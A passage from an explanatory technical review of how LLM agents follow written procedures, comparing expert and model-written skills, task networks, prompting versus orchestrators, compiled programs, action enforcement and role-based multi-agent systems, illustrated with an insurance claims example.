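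The studies' conflicting results therefore don't settle whether experts or models write better procedures. Neither study gave an expert and a model the same information and then tested both texts on the same agent. SkillsBench also screened its task instructions for machine-written text but not its skills, so a model may have helped write some of the curated skills counted here as human-written.

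Practitioners have also objected that a fresh model can add nothing to what it could already produce. An engineer cited in O'Reilly's *Agent skills work* repeated the exercise with skills drawn from real debugging sessions and got much stronger results. That is one person's replication, but it agrees with Agent Skills' warning that a model without material from the field produces vague instructions such as "handle errors appropriately". An insurer could reasonably let a model draft the skill from past claims files and a handler's notes, as long as a handler checks the draft and someone compares results with and without the skill.

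### Writing the procedure as a task network

A numbered list becomes hard to follow when its steps have steps of their own. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, use a hierarchical task network instead, a form that planning researchers have worked with for nearly 50 years. A network consists of tasks and methods. A method is a tuple (head, task, pre, subtasks), which gives its name, the task it breaks down, any conditions that must hold first, and an ordered list of smaller tasks. The breaking down stops at primitive tasks, which the model can carry out directly. In the system that Hsiao and colleagues built, a method also has a condition for deciding when the task is complete. Step 3 of the claims routine might look like this:

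- **Check coverage.** Complete when the notes name the clause that covers or excludes the loss.
  - **Read the policy.** Complete when the notes give its start and end dates and its type of cover.
  - **Check the exclusions.** Complete when the notes list each exclusion for this claim type and whether it applies.
  - **Record the decision.** Complete when the file is marked covered, excluded or unsure.

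The software keeps a list of tasks and replaces the first one with its subtasks until it reaches a primitive task. The model works on that task and then requests a check. A separate model call compares the files with the completion condition, and the software moves on only if the condition holds.

Hsiao and colleagues give a condition for when this improves the odds. Let P(κⱼ) be the chance of completing subtask j. Dividing a task into n subtasks helps if

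P(whole task) < P(κ₀) × P(κ₁) × … × P(κₙ₋₁).

Dividing a task is meant to make each part easier, because the model sees only what it needs for that part. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of completing each of four subtasks, it has about a 66% chance of completing them all. Dividing the task would then help an agent that completes the undivided task half the time and hurt one that completes it 80% of the time.

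Hsiao and colleagues found large gains for fairly weak models. On 43 travel requests, GPT-oss-120b never picked a correct outward flight without a network. With a hand-written one, it got the outward flight right in 81.4% of cases, both flights in 60.5%, and both flights and the hotel in 39.5%. On a block-stacking puzzle, GPT-oss-20b with a network beat GPT-oss-120b without one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote networks for two of the problems. These worked better than no network, but results were mixed when compared with the hand-written ones, and the team found Gemini's networks generally less specific.

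Part of the gain has little to do with expertise. Without a task network, GPT-oss-120b often read the same two files over and over until it ran out of steps. Hsiao and colleagues reduced this on problems such as block-stacking by telling the model in the goal to take notes on both files. With a network, the software also presented one task at a time and checked each result, so the experiment can't show how much a task network would help as plain text in a skill file.

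Extra structure can also hinder an agent. Szeider gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a tool for keeping its own to-do list on 20 hard problems, and its successes fell from 52 of 60 runs to 45. The tool helped on three problems that the agent had mostly failed without it, but on three others the agent went from succeeding every time to failing every time. With so few problems, the overall drop could be due to chance, but the tool clearly increased token use, which almost tripled on easy problems.

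### What experts leave out

Experts often leave out what everyone in their field takes for granted. In one SkillsBench task, agents must identify river stations at risk of flooding from streamflow records. Agents without a skill tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and passed 1.9% of runs. With a skill that specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. A hydrologist describing the job might well say "estimate the flood frequency" and never mention the distribution.

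Li and colleagues found similar details in the skills for the ten tasks that improved most, which gained 67 points on average. These skills named the right data source and its quirks, gave exact file formats, or included a script with sensible default values. Some of these details matched what the checker inspected, so part of the gain may come from learning the test's requirements. But an insurer's payment system also has strict formats that an agent needs to know.

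Prerequisites and stopping points are also easy to forget. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) counts both as part of procedural knowledge, along with the actions, their order and how a task breaks into parts. An expert writing from memory will probably remember the actions but may forget to say when to stop searching for missing papers.

A trial run brings out much of this. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* advises authors to begin with two or three concrete uses, each with a trigger and a list of steps. Agent Skills recommends doing a real task together with the agent and recording every correction along the way. Suppose a handler tries the draft claims skill on three old files:

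- On the first, the agent reads the current policy. The handler points out that the terms on the date of the loss apply, and step 3 gets half a sentence more.
- On the second, the agent asks the victim of a car theft for photographs of the damage, because the document list for motor claims includes them. Theft needs its own list.
- On the third, the agent accepts a repair estimate that the handler thinks is inflated. She can't say exactly why. If she can't turn her suspicion into a rule, she can at least have the skill send estimates above a certain amount to a colleague.

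The handler needs to watch the tool calls as well as the decisions, because the agent can skip a step and still reach the correct decision. Running the same files without the skill also helps. Lines that make no difference may be worth deleting, and the mistakes the agent still makes show what the skill should cover. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* describes internal skills that provide templates with common pitfalls, and others that cover coding styles Claude doesn't handle well by default.

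A procedure should be tried on more than one case. Belikova and colleagues had four different systems revise a presentation skill and a spreadsheet skill, using either one practice task or up to five. Using more practice tasks gave better scores on new tasks in all eight comparisons, although each skill had only three new tasks. The trial cases should also come from the people who will use the skill. Revising a PDF skill on project managers' tasks raised their score by 11.7 points, and revising it on data scientists' tasks raised theirs by 6.2. Using either revised version for the other job lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Claims handlers and fraud investigators read the same policies for different purposes, so they may need separate skills.

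## Giving the model the whole procedure or directing it step by step

Once an organisation has written its procedure down, it can include the whole text in the model's prompt at every call, or use software to keep track of the task and show the model only the part it needs now. With the whole procedure, the model can plan ahead and cope with a customer who jumps between topics, but it has more to read and more ways to go wrong. Researchers have tested both approaches and come to opposite conclusions, largely because they built and measured different things.

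### One claim under three designs

Suppose a customer writes that someone stole her car last night. She hasn't sent the police report that the insurer requires.

With the whole procedure in the prompt, the model receives all five steps of the claims routine, followed by her message. In a single call, it identifies a motor claim, finds that the police report is missing and requests it. When she sends the report, the scaffold calls the model again with the same five steps and the longer conversation. Nothing outside the conversation records that the claim has reached step 3, so the model has to infer the current step on each call.

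With an orchestrator like the one Dennis and colleagues built, the prompt at step 2 contains only the conversation and the instructions for that step. The model asks the customer for the police report. In separate calls that the customer never sees, it picks the branch "incomplete" until the report arrives, and then "complete". The orchestrator then replaces the instructions with those for step 3. Until then, the model has no information about coverage rules or settlement offers.

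Yu and colleagues use a compiler, a program that translates rules into another form, to turn the procedure into pseudo-code. In their format, part of the claims routine could look like this:

```
handle_claim
  P1  Collect the policy number, claim type and date of loss.
  C1  Call check_documents(claim) → docs
  C2  If docs.holds is false: ask for the missing papers, repeat C1.
  C3  Call check_coverage(policy, date) → cover
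  C4  If cover.holds is false: refuse and cite cover.evidence.
  X1  Make an offer.
```

check_coverage
  R1  Rule: the policy covers this loss on this date.
  R2  Verify with open_policy(policy number).
  R3  Return {holds, evidence}, where evidence gives the tool,
      its arguments and an excerpt of the result.
```

The model starts with only `handle_claim` in view. At C3 it uses a special tool to call `check_coverage`. The software puts `handle_claim` on a stack, a list whose newest item is removed first, and shows the model `check_coverage` instead. The model opens the policy and returns a verdict with an excerpt. The software then brings back `handle_claim` with the verdict filled in and the cursor, which marks the current step, at C4. If `check_coverage` itself called another check, such as confirming the customer's identity, the stack would grow by one item and still record where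 to return.

| | Whole procedure in the prompt | Orchestrator | Compiled program with a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in view during the coverage check | All five steps | Step 3 | `check_coverage` |
| What picks the next step | The model, while writing its reply | A separate model call | The model, through a tool |
| Where the position is | Only in the conversation | In the orchestrator | On the stack |

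The requirement to return evidence is meant to prevent the ungrounded approval in the stolen-car case. Under the program's rules, an agent that never opened the policy has no excerpt to return. The software still lets it return a verdict, but the log will show a verdict without a matching look-up.

### The test that favoured the whole procedure

Dennis and colleagues compared the first two designs using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both. They ran 200 conversations per design in each of three domains: travel booking, technical support for the video-call program Zoom, and insurance claims. A second copy of Claude Sonnet played the customer, working from a brief with details such as a destination, a budget and a temperament. It was not shown the flowchart. Claude Sonnet also graded the transcripts from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without being told which design had produced them. A conversation counted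 as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success, meaning the agent did not follow the procedure properly to an end point.

| Per conversation | Travel | Zoom | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the flowchart | 14 | 14 | 55 |
| Failure rate, whole procedure | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Failure rate, orchestrator | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Model calls, whole procedure | 8.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Model calls, orchestrator | 10.8 | 9.4 | 17.3 |
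| Tokens, whole procedure | 27,687 | 21,429 | 68,132 |
| Tokens, orchestrator | 17,645 | 12,517 | 42,876 |
| Cost, whole procedure | $0.103 | $0.076 | $0.223 |
| Cost, orchestrator | $0.077 | $0.054 | $0.174 |

The gaps in failure rates are too large to be due to chance. The orchestrator made more calls but used fewer tokens, because the design without it resends the whole procedure with every call. The insurance flowchart is about 4,000 tokens long, so ten calls account for about 40,000 of that design's 68,000 tokens. Leaving out the orchestrator costs about five cents more per claim and avoids 12 failures per hundred claims, or roughly 40 cents per avoided failure. That is far less than it costs to have a claims handler fix a failed claim.

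A Claude model may favour text that Claude wrote freely over text that it wrote to a template, so Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade all 1,200 conversations again. The whole procedure scored significantly higher in all 15 comparisons (five criteria in three domains) when Claude was the judge, and in 11 when GPT-4.1 was. The orchestrator did not score significantly higher in any comparison with either judge. With GPT-4.1, the differences in task success, accuracy and consistency remained significant in every domain.

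The difference in naturalness almost disappeared in GPT-4.1's ratings, which were about 4 for both designs. Claude had given the whole-procedure conversations an average of 5.00 in all three domains, although its instructions said that a 5 should be rare. GPT-4.1 also scored the orchestrator slightly higher for handling surprises in the Zoom and insurance conversations, but chance could explain those differences.

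### Routing errors

Many of the orchestrator's failures began with a routing error, in which the extra model call picks the wrong branch. In one insurance conversation, a driver who had hit a deer had already described the accident and the damage. The orchestrator then moved the claim to a coverage node, whose instructions made the agent ask for the same details again. The conversation kept repeating itself and never reached a settlement. In other failed conversations, the orchestrator skipped phases of a claim or ended a travel booking before the customer had what they wanted.

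Even a low rate of routing errors adds up over a conversation. The average insurance conversation had 26.4 turns, about half of them the agent's, and 17.3 model calls, which leaves about four calls for routing. If every wrong branch ruined the claim, an error rate of just over 3% per routing call would raise the failure rate from 5% to 17%. An agent with the whole procedure in its prompt can also misjudge its position, but it reassesses it at the next message. An orchestrator stores the mistake and keeps giving the model the wrong instructions until a branch leads back to the right step.

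Some of these errors may come from how this orchestrator was built. At the first decision hub in the travel flowchart, the node's instructions tell the model to check whether any information is missing, and then either to request it or to present travel options. The extra call that picks the branch repeats this check and can give a different result. For example, the agent might present three trips while the router classifies the dates as missing. Dennis and colleagues describe related problems, such as several branch conditions being true at once, or a node's instructions conflicting with what the customer has just said.

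The transcripts Dennis and colleagues print are less convincing than their averages. In the Zoom example, other participants can't hear the customer. The agent with the whole procedure suggests checking the browser's microphone permission, and the customer finds it switched off. The orchestrated agent makes the same suggestion, but the simulated customer replies that the browser already has permission. The second agent therefore faced a different fault, yet they present the pair as evidence that the first agent was better at diagnosis. Accidents like this should roughly even out over 200 conversations, but they can't in a single pair of transcripts.

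### Whether orchestration is obsolete

Dennis and colleagues claim in their title that in-context prompting makes orchestration obsolete for procedural tasks. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that a strong model handles a conversation better with a short procedure in its prompt than with the one orchestration framework they tested. They acknowledge that orchestration may still help with smaller models, with tools that change external systems, and in systems that combine several models.

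The customers were simulated, and the agents had no tools with consequences, so the test couldn't reveal errors such as paying the wrong person. The judges also couldn't detect ungrounded answers. A difference in the prompts may have helped the whole-procedure design. Its prompt instructed the model to continue to an end point, which the task success score measured. The orchestrator's published prompts contain no such instruction.

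Two companies that sell systems of this kind found the opposite. In *Arbor*, Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested a decision tree that Sword Health, a digital health company, uses to triage patients with pain. The tree has 449 nodes and takes up about 120,000 tokens, some 30 times as many as the insurance flowchart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the correct node in 43.3% of turns with the whole tree in its prompt, and in 91.1% when it saw only the current node and its outgoing branches. Silva and colleagues used the same model as Dennis and colleagues, and also built their orchestrator with LangGraph.

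Nine other model configurations improved too, and the average rose from 58.8% to 88.2%. The gain was small for models that already did well with the long prompt, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which went from 83.9% to 90.9%. Unlike in the insurance test, directing the model step by step lowered the cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the orchestrator cost less than 3 cents a turn, compared with 43 cents for sending the whole tree, but it took almost twice as long to reply.

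The order of the calls may matter as much as the length of the tree. Silva and colleagues have the model choose its position in the tree before it writes a message. It can pass through several nodes in one turn if the patient has already answered their questions, or stay at the current node if it needs more information. A separate call then writes the message using the reasoning from the first, so the message is less likely to contradict the chosen branch. Three physiotherapists who rated 50 pairs of messages found no clear difference in quality between the designs when both had reached the correct node.

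The results come from only 174 turns in 20 recorded conversations, and the test counted a request for clarification as an error if the clinician had moved on. The test also scored each turn separately, given the recorded conversation up to that point, so an error on one turn could not affect later ones. In live use it could, and the system cannot detect when its stored position no longer matches the conversation. Models newer than the 2025 ones tested may cope better with a tree of this length.

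Working tools also make a difference. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested customer service agents on 703 simulated conversations. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs orchestrated agents in call centres. In their orchestrator, code, not the model, makes every routing decision based on a tool's output, for example by checking whether a risk level is "acceptable". The score measures how accurately the agent fills in the details of each tool call, and a conversation scores zero if any call is missing, unnecessary or out of order.

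| GPT-4o's score | Whole procedure in the prompt | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The two designs performed equally well when every tool worked. When a tool failed, the agent with the whole procedure often carried on with later steps that depended on the missing result. The orchestrated agent couldn't easily do that, because it had access only to the current node's tools. This favours the orchestrator for a claims agent whose policy database sometimes goes down. But Balaji and colleagues tested only older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a newer model may be better at stopping after an error.

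LangGraph's makers don't recommend graphs for everything either. In *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph*, Runkle and Chase (2026) suggest them for work with a predictable structure, such as a compliance process that needs approval before any external action. A LangGraph node can be ordinary code, and an approval check in code works the same way every time. For open-ended research, they first built fixed workflows and then switched to an agent that plans its own steps. They sell tools for building agents, so their advice is not neutral, but the conversations in the Dennis study didn't include anything like the compliance process.

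### Compiling the procedure into a program

Yu and colleagues separate the effect of how a procedure is written from the effect of how much the model sees. Their compiler turns SOPBench's machine-readable rules into pseudo-code without using a language model. They then run the same tasks in three versions:

- The agent sees SOPBench's own prose in full at every call.
- The agent sees the full compiled program at every call.
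- The agent sees only the active part of the program, while the stack keeps its place.

Any difference between the first two versions comes from how the procedure is written, and any difference between the last two comes from the stack and what it shows. The table gives the share of banking tasks that each model passed:

| Model | Prose in full | Program in full | Active part only |
|---|---|---|---|
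| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from the compiled text, with the whole program still in the prompt. DeepSeek scored 88.0% when the compiled content was written as prose, so the pseudo-code itself wasn't essential. The compiled content specifies how to verify each condition, puts login checks before the steps that depend on them, and requires evidence. Adding the verification instructions to the end of the original prose raised the score only to 76.8%, so placing each instruction next to its rule seems to help. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did worse when the original prose was put into code format.

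Showing only the active part raised DeepSeek's score by another 6.4 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 14.4 and GPT-4o-mini's by 26.4. DeepSeek's gain on banking alone could be due to chance, because it amounts to eight tasks and many tasks share a template. The evidence is stronger across all seven SOPBench domains, where DeepSeek passed 58 tasks with the stack that it failed with the full program, and 19 the other way around. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the counts were 75 and 31.

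DeepSeek's gains came almost entirely from tasks it should have refused. Its share of correct refusals in banking rose from 68.6% with the prose to 93.0% with the full program and 100% with the active part. Its scores on tasks where it should have acted barely changed, at 74.4%, 71.8% and 76.9%. With a similar improvement, an insurer could expect to make fewer wrong payments, but not to pay many more valid claims.

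These scores exclude nine of the 134 banking tasks. Yu and colleagues removed them before comparing the versions because they belonged to three types of task on which no earlier run in their records had succeeded. They later confirmed faults in the simulator for two of the types. In one, the software reports that it has paid a bill but never updates the balance. The third type, opening an account, turned out to be possible. If all nine count as failures, DeepSeek's scores fall to 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%, in the same order and with similar gaps. The agent should have acted in all nine, so removing them raised the share of tasks that call for a refusal to 86 of 125.

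Yu and colleagues tested whether hiding the rest of the program matters with a control that showed DeepSeek the active part first and the complete program below it. On 819 tasks from all seven domains, DeepSeek passed 88.2% with the full program alone, 91.0% in the control and 92.9% with the active part alone. More than half of the gain therefore came from pointing the model to its current position. Hiding everything else added slightly less than two points, and the evidence for this second effect is weaker.

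The small Qwen model still scored only 55.2% under the same control, which restored the full program. Of the 39 banking tasks that required action, it completed 18 with the plain program and four with the stack. GPT-4o-mini often kept checking after it had done what the customer asked. Even these two models answered almost perfectly when the researchers asked them directly where they were in the program, but they didn't reliably act on that knowledge without a prompt to do so.

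The stack also used more tokens. A banking task averaged 168,602 prompt tokens with only the active part of the program, 85,867 with the full program and 109,553 with the original prose. The instructions at each step are short, but moving through the program takes many more calls, each of which resends the conversation.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, a strong model did well with a clear and complete procedure in its prompt. The compiled text gave DeepSeek 16 of its 22.4 points on banking without hiding anything from the model. The studies disagree about the effect of showing the model less, and their two systems limit what it sees in different ways.

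The orchestrator in the Dennis study shows the model a single node, while the active part of a compiled program is usually larger. In the claims example, `handle_claim` lists every stage from collecting details to making an offer, and it comes back into view after each check with the results filled in. The model therefore has the upcoming stages in view as well as the current one. The model also does its own routing, so no separate routing call can contradict its reply.

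The studies also grade different things. Dennis and colleagues graded how well a conversation held together, so an agent lost points for repeating a question. SOPBench grades the look-ups and the final database. An agent that asks for the same detail twice but never pays an invalid claim would do badly on the first test and well on the second. Both procedures are short, so length doesn't explain the difference, but it probably explains much of the gain that Silva and colleagues found with their 120,000-token tree.

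Results for weak models conflict more directly. GPT-4o-mini lost 26 points with the stack, but its average score rose from 0.437 to 0.649 with the orchestrator in the study by Balaji and colleagues. This is probably because their orchestrator does the bookkeeping in code, while the stack design depends on the model to call each check, report the verdict and move on. Yu and colleagues tested part of this explanation by requiring the same bookkeeping while showing the model the full program. GPT-4o-mini passed nine fewer tasks with the bookkeeping than without it, a drop that could be due to chance, so the bookkeeping alone doesn't account for the whole loss.

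No study has yet run the same procedure through both kinds of system and scored it both ways. Yu and colleagues also note that they didn't compare their stack with simpler aids, such as a checklist. An insurer whose routine fits on a few pages has good reason to start with the whole text in the prompt, organised so that each rule includes a way to verify it. If the agent loses its place, adding a line at the top that states the current step is an easy fix to try next. An orchestrator makes more sense for a routine with hundreds of steps, or one in which code can decide most of the branches. Some insurers may instead prefer to train a small model to follow the procedure, as the Dennis group has done with its flowcharts.

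### Recording deviations or blocking them

Software that tracks a procedure also has to handle departures from it. Under soft enforcement, the software allows the action and records the deviation, while under hard enforcement it blocks the action. If the agent tries to pay for the stolen car before opening the policy, a soft system makes the payment and flags it in the log, while a hard system returns an error without making the payment.

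Yu and colleagues chose soft enforcement for their stack because customers change their minds halfway through and evidence can arrive in several valid orders. A rule requiring one particular look-up would block an agent that had properly confirmed the cover from another document in the file. They argue that a mistakenly blocked action can't be recovered, while a recorded deviation can be reviewed. Their log shows which check produced each verdict, so releasing one step at a time also creates an audit trail.

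A log can't recover money already sent to a thief, though, and Yu and colleagues themselves say that irreversible actions still need hard guards in the tools. Such a guard works the same way however weak or distracted the model is. It can also be as small as the short Python checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which compare a tool call with the current state of the database before allowing it. The paper reports that blocking calls can raise task success as well as compliance, because a wrong change to the database can make the rest of the task impossible.

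*AgentLTL* (2026) describes tests in which the software blocked calls that broke the procedure and sent the model a warning. Models rarely repeated a blocked call. They did so 0.16% of the time after a warning about a wrong branch, and 4.08% of the time after a warning about errors in the details they had passed to a tool. These rates measure only whether the model repeated the blocked call, and it may have done something equally wrong instead.

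Blocking an unsafe action also doesn't complete the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that it doesn't ensure the task ends safely either. An agent blocked from making a payment might leave the customer without an answer, or tell her that the money is on its way. To address this, *PolicyGuide* (2026) tracks the whole workflow and tells the agent what to correct. It had the best overall pass^4 (four successes in four runs) of the systems compared on three domains of τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. However, a language model judges each step, so the tracker can be wrong too.

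Code can only block what it can test. In the claims routine, it can stop a payment that exceeds the limit, goes out on a lapsed policy or comes before any policy look-up, but it can't judge a repair estimate or the wording of a letter. Hard enforcement therefore suits the few steps that are both testable and difficult to undo, and soft enforcement suits the rest. Each block also needs an exception route, such as passing the claim to a senior colleague, so that a customer with valid cover but unusual paperwork can still get paid.

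## Dividing the procedure among role-playing agents

Role scaffolds give each model instance one job, copying the way companies split a procedure among employees. An insurer, for example, divides a claim among an intake clerk, a coverage analyst and a settlement officer. Two systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, popularised the idea by simulating software companies.

These systems combine three features. Each instance gets a role label, such as "architect". It hands its work to the next instance, in some systems as a document with a prescribed form. Another instance, or a program, then checks the result. A system could use any of these features without the others. For example, one agent could write every document in turn, or a checker could review the work of an agent with no role label.

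### MetaGPT: passing documents down a line

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, give each instance a name, a goal, constraints and tools suited to its job. The work then moves through five roles:

1. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document with goals, user stories and a comparison with competing products.
2. The architect turns the requirements into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, with a diagram of how the parts call each other.
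3. The project manager breaks the design into tasks, treating each code file as a separate one.
4. The engineer writes the code, runs it with tests and fixes errors, with at most three retries.
5. The quality assurance engineer writes unit tests and reviews the code for remaining bugs.

The instances publish their documents in a shared pool. Each instance subscribes to the documents its role needs and starts only when it has received them all. Hong and colleagues chose fixed documents over conversation because details get distorted as people retell them.

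MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. Hong and colleagues compared this with the 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 alone, but their own appendix contains a stronger baseline:

| Set-up with GPT-4 | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's published figure | 67% |
| One call, reply used as it came | 72.4% |
| One call, code extracted from the reply | 81.2% |
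| MetaGPT without running its code | about 81.7% |
| MetaGPT in full | 85.9% |

The fourth figure follows from their finding that running the code added 4.2 points. On this test, then, the roles and documents added almost nothing to the score of a single call, and nearly all of the remaining gain came from running the code. HumanEval is a poor test of teamwork, though, because each exercise requires one short function, which leaves a product manager or architect little to do.

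### ChatDev: agreeing through conversation

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has its agents talk instead. It divides the work into design, coding and testing, and then into five smaller tasks. Two agents discuss each task, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. For example, a reviewer might ask a programmer to fix an endless loop. The programmer can ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library, before answering. The conversation ends when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Only the agreed result goes on to the next phase.

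Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev against MetaGPT and GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent, with GPT-3.5 as the model in all three:

| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs without placeholder code | 50% | 48% | 56% |
| Programs that compile and run | 36% | 41% | 88% |
| Overall quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Tokens per program | 7,183 | 29,279 | 22,949 |

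Hong and colleagues had found the reverse. On seven software projects, they rated MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 for running properly and ChatDev's 2.25, so each team's system won on its own test. The choice of language model may explain part of the reversal, because MetaGPT's rating on five projects fell from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5. The measures also differ. Qian and colleagues' quality score multiplies the first two rows of the table by the similarity between the program's text and the request. A program that opens an empty window could do well on both rows.

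### Whether the role label helps

Removing the roles from ChatDev's prompts lowered its quality score from 0.40 to 0.22, the largest drop in any of Qian and colleagues' ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time. But this ablation removed useful instructions along with the job titles. The programmer's role description included an instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, and the reviewer's included one to look carefully for bugs. Without these instructions, the programmer wrote command-line programs and the reviewer gave only general feedback.

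Studies of expert personas come closer to testing the label alone. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, gave models prompts such as "You are a world-class physics expert" before difficult academic questions and found no reliable gain in accuracy. Compared with using no persona, expert personas from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often did. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the study covered six models and graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and its result contradicts advice OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often give.

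*Principled Personas* (2025) sets the modest standard that a model should score no worse with a relevant expert persona than without one. In tests of nine models on 27 tasks, expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details in a persona could lower scores by almost 30 points.

These studies mostly measure answers to set questions, so they are only a rough guide to long agent runs. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) argues that measuring accuracy alone misses how a persona changes the way a model carries out an open-ended task. ChatDev's graphical interfaces are one such change. The prompt "You are an experienced coverage analyst" might change the tone of an insurer's letter, but it doesn't include the company's rule on keys left in the car. Basil and colleagues likewise recommend task-specific instructions instead of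 a persona.

### What the documents and checks add

Hong and colleagues also removed roles from MetaGPT and averaged the results over two tasks:

| Roles present | Rating for running properly, 1 to 4 | Corrections by hand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
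| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The documents are a plausible reason for the improvement, since an engineer working from a one-line request has to guess what the program should do. But the comparison used only two tasks, and removing a role also removes its label and its model call. Hong and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative, a single agent that writes the requirements, design and task list before it codes.

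A prescribed document helps most when its author knows what later steps need. If a customer mentions that she left her keys in the stolen car, but the intake clerk passes on only "car stolen overnight, police report attached", the coverage analyst can't apply the exclusion for keys left in the car. A form with a field for the location of the keys would prevent this, but its author has to think of including that field.

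Fixed formats also create new ways to fail. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors in AgentVerse, a system in which a model must first list a set number of team members in a specific format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, format errors caused 53% of the failures on a general knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. The other failures were wrong answers from the team.

The evidence for checking is strongest when the check runs the code. When MetaGPT's engineer agent could run its code, people made an average of 0.83 corrections per project, down from 2.25. In ChatDev, review by another instance raised the share of programs that ran from 74% to 81%, and testing with error messages from the computer raised it to 88%. However, more programs contained placeholder code after these stages, and overall quality rose by less than 0.03, almost all of it from testing.

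A later role doesn't automatically check an earlier one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability from weak evidence because the later stages never verified it. Similarly, the settlement officer in the claims routine needs to open the policy, not just read the analyst's summary, to catch the mistake.

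### How role teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited study of these failures. Six annotators examined runs from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and grouped the problems they found without starting from a fixed list. Three annotators then labelled the same runs independently and refined the definitions until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. A language model labelled the larger collection of runs, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

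The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes. Cemri and colleagues revised the shares of failures when they enlarged their data, but some later papers, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), quote the older figures.

| Category | Failure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 0.5% | 1.5% |
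| | Repeating steps | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Coordination | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% |
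| Verification | Ending too early | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| | Not verifying, or only partly | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| | Verifying incorrectly | 6.7% | 9.1% |

These are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several. Agents rarely stepped out of their roles. They most often failed by repeating steps or acting against their own reasoning, which an agent working alone can also do. Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring input depend most clearly on having a team, and together they account for about 13% of failures in the earlier version and 10% in the later one. The taxonomy covers only teams, so it can't show how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided.

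Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents debated an answer over several rounds. In most, the agents failed to correct an error or settled on a bad consensus, and many of the failures began after the agents first saw each other's answers. An insurer that wants a second opinion on coverage should therefore probably have the second instance of the model record its verdict before it sees the first verdict.

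Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems. One of them, ChatDev, succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer role prompts, which among other things specified who could end a discussion, raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a new structure that sent work back until it passed review reached 13 (40.6%). Differences this small could be due to chance, even if neither change caused any new failures.

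Their other test, on 200 mathematics problems, compared better instructions with more roles. The original system, built with the AG2 framework, paired a student with an assistant that could run code. One change was to rewrite the prompt and add a verification step, and the other was to divide the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

| Model | Original | Rewritten prompt | Three roles |
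|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

Rewriting the prompt worked better than adding roles when the model was GPT-4, and about as well when it was GPT-4o. An organisation that wants a verification step can therefore try adding it to the existing instructions before creating a verifier agent.

### One agent against a team at equal cost

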